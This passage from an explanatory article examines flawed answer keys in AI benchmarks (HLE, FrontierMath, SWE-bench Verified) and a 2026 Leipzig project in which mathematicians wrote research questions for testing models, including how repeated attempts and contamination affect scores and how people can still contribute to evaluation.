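GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the set. The published results for all seven models imply shares between 24% and 29%. With that many faulty questions, even a model that is always right might not score much above 75% on the original exam. A score of 61.4% would then be about four-fifths of the highest possible score.

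The errors lowered every model's score, but the seven models finished in the same order with and without them, apart from two that had been tied. Developers who used HLE only to compare models were probably not misled by much, but those who read 40% as a measure of how far models were from expert knowledge were misled more.

The revisions can also be disputed. One question was about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the share of the draft that is accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two runs do their arithmetic slightly differently on real hardware. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could still defend the original. Zhai and colleagues also used models' attempts as evidence, which could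 favour corrections that agree with the models.

Experts vetted FrontierMath's problems, but many still had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42%. It revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026).

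Software tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source projects and runs tests on the model's repair. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. Its second check, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct repairs.

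That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, since models usually passed their tests. But if a developer studied only the frequent failures to learn what models can't do, more than half of those problems would have faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

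### What does an unsolved question cost in 2026?

Stump and colleagues give unusually good evidence of what specialists can still do. Between April 1 and May 15, 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them at a three-day workshop in Leipzig with 35 participants. Nobody was paid for questions, but the host institute helped with travel costs and paid to run the models.

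Each question needed a single answer that was hard to guess. Five models each tried it once, and the writer could continue only if at most three answered correctly. Writers were also not allowed to make models fail by relying on unpublished results, a long calculation or a misleading symbol, such as a variable called π that isn't the number.

The organisers then gave the questions to more models and allowed more attempts. The last column below shows the 105 days participants spent at the workshop (35 people for three days) divided by the number of questions still unsolved.

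| Date in 2026 | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model | Workshop days per unsolved question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | ten models, once each | 44 | 41 | 2.6 |
| May 22 | three models, 20 times each | 75 | 16 | 6.6 |
| June 2 | two models, three times each | 88 | 2 | 53 |
| September 28 | nine model set-ups, once each | 91 | 1 | 105 |

This is only a rough guide to cost, because the workshop also had talks and discussions, some people contributed from elsewhere, and the rules didn't require questions that every model failed. Writers who aimed only for such questions might have produced more lasting ones. Still, the cost per unsolved question rose about 20-fold in three weeks without anyone writing a new question.

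Much of the early drop came from repetition. GPT-5.5 answered 27 questions correctly in all 20 attempts and 25 in none, and was inconsistent on the other 48. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a question each time. It will fail a single attempt 85% of the time, so the question looks hard, but in 20 attempts it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96.$$

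HLE's selection had the same limitation. A writer who sees one attempt can't tell whether the model failed just that once or nearly always fails. The strongest models of September 2026 left four questions unsolved in their single attempts, but weaker models had solved two of those questions in May, when they had 20 tries.

The September scores may also overstate the models' progress. The models tested then could search the web and run code, which those in the first stage could not, and the questions had been public since June. Stump and colleagues expect later models to do better partly because their training data will include the papers behind the questions. They nevertheless conclude that questions in the style of exercises on published research have reached their limits as a test of the best models, though they remain informative for weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41 questions in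 September, though it could not run code.

Many of the mathematicians would have preferred to ask about their current, unpublished research. Such questions would probably have produced more failures, but some of those failures would only have shown that the model had no access to unpublished results. Those questions may become easy once the results are published.

### What people can still contribute

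People can choose what kind of task to test a model on without knowing more than the model does. The designers of ARC-AGI did this when they moved from static puzzles to games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that by early 2026 the best models scored over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. More puzzles of the same type would have exposed few failures. On the games, the best score was close to zero, though untrained people can do them. This advantage lasted only months, so designers will have to keep finding new types of task.

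People also have to decide which failures matter. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but not the ability to do research independently. Adding more closed questions, however hard, wouldn't test that ability.

People who use a model or read its work can notice odd behaviour that no question was designed to reveal. In early trials for the Leipzig project, models that could run code often attempted enormous calculations until their time ran out, and did worse than without code. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search but no way to run code, often used up its budget on repeated searches. It gave no answer to 16 questions and solved only 68. With code and a higher effort setting, it solved 90. In the scores, these failures would appear only as missing or wrong answers. Someone has to read the model's work to see what went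 wrong, but they don't need to know how to solve the problem. Automated red teaming similarly needs people who can recognise a harm that the program missed.

Judging answers is harder when the model knows more than the judge, but models can also help with the judging. In Leipzig, a language model flagged 16 possible mistakes in the questions. After checking these, the authors made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and dropped three questions. They later corrected four more answers after comparing them with models' solutions. In several cases, a contributor had already spotted an error just by writing out a full solution.

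Reviewers who check only the questions where models disagree with the answer key will miss errors in the key that the models also make. The last human review in Leipzig covered only questions that no model had solved, so its corrections could raise the models' scores but not lower them. A fair check would include a random sample of the questions that models apparently got right.

Reviewers also cannot simply adopt the model's answer when it differs from the writer's. The Leipzig authors corrected four answers late in the project, and three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. In the fourth case, the writer and the model were both wrong, and the author found a different answer in their own review.
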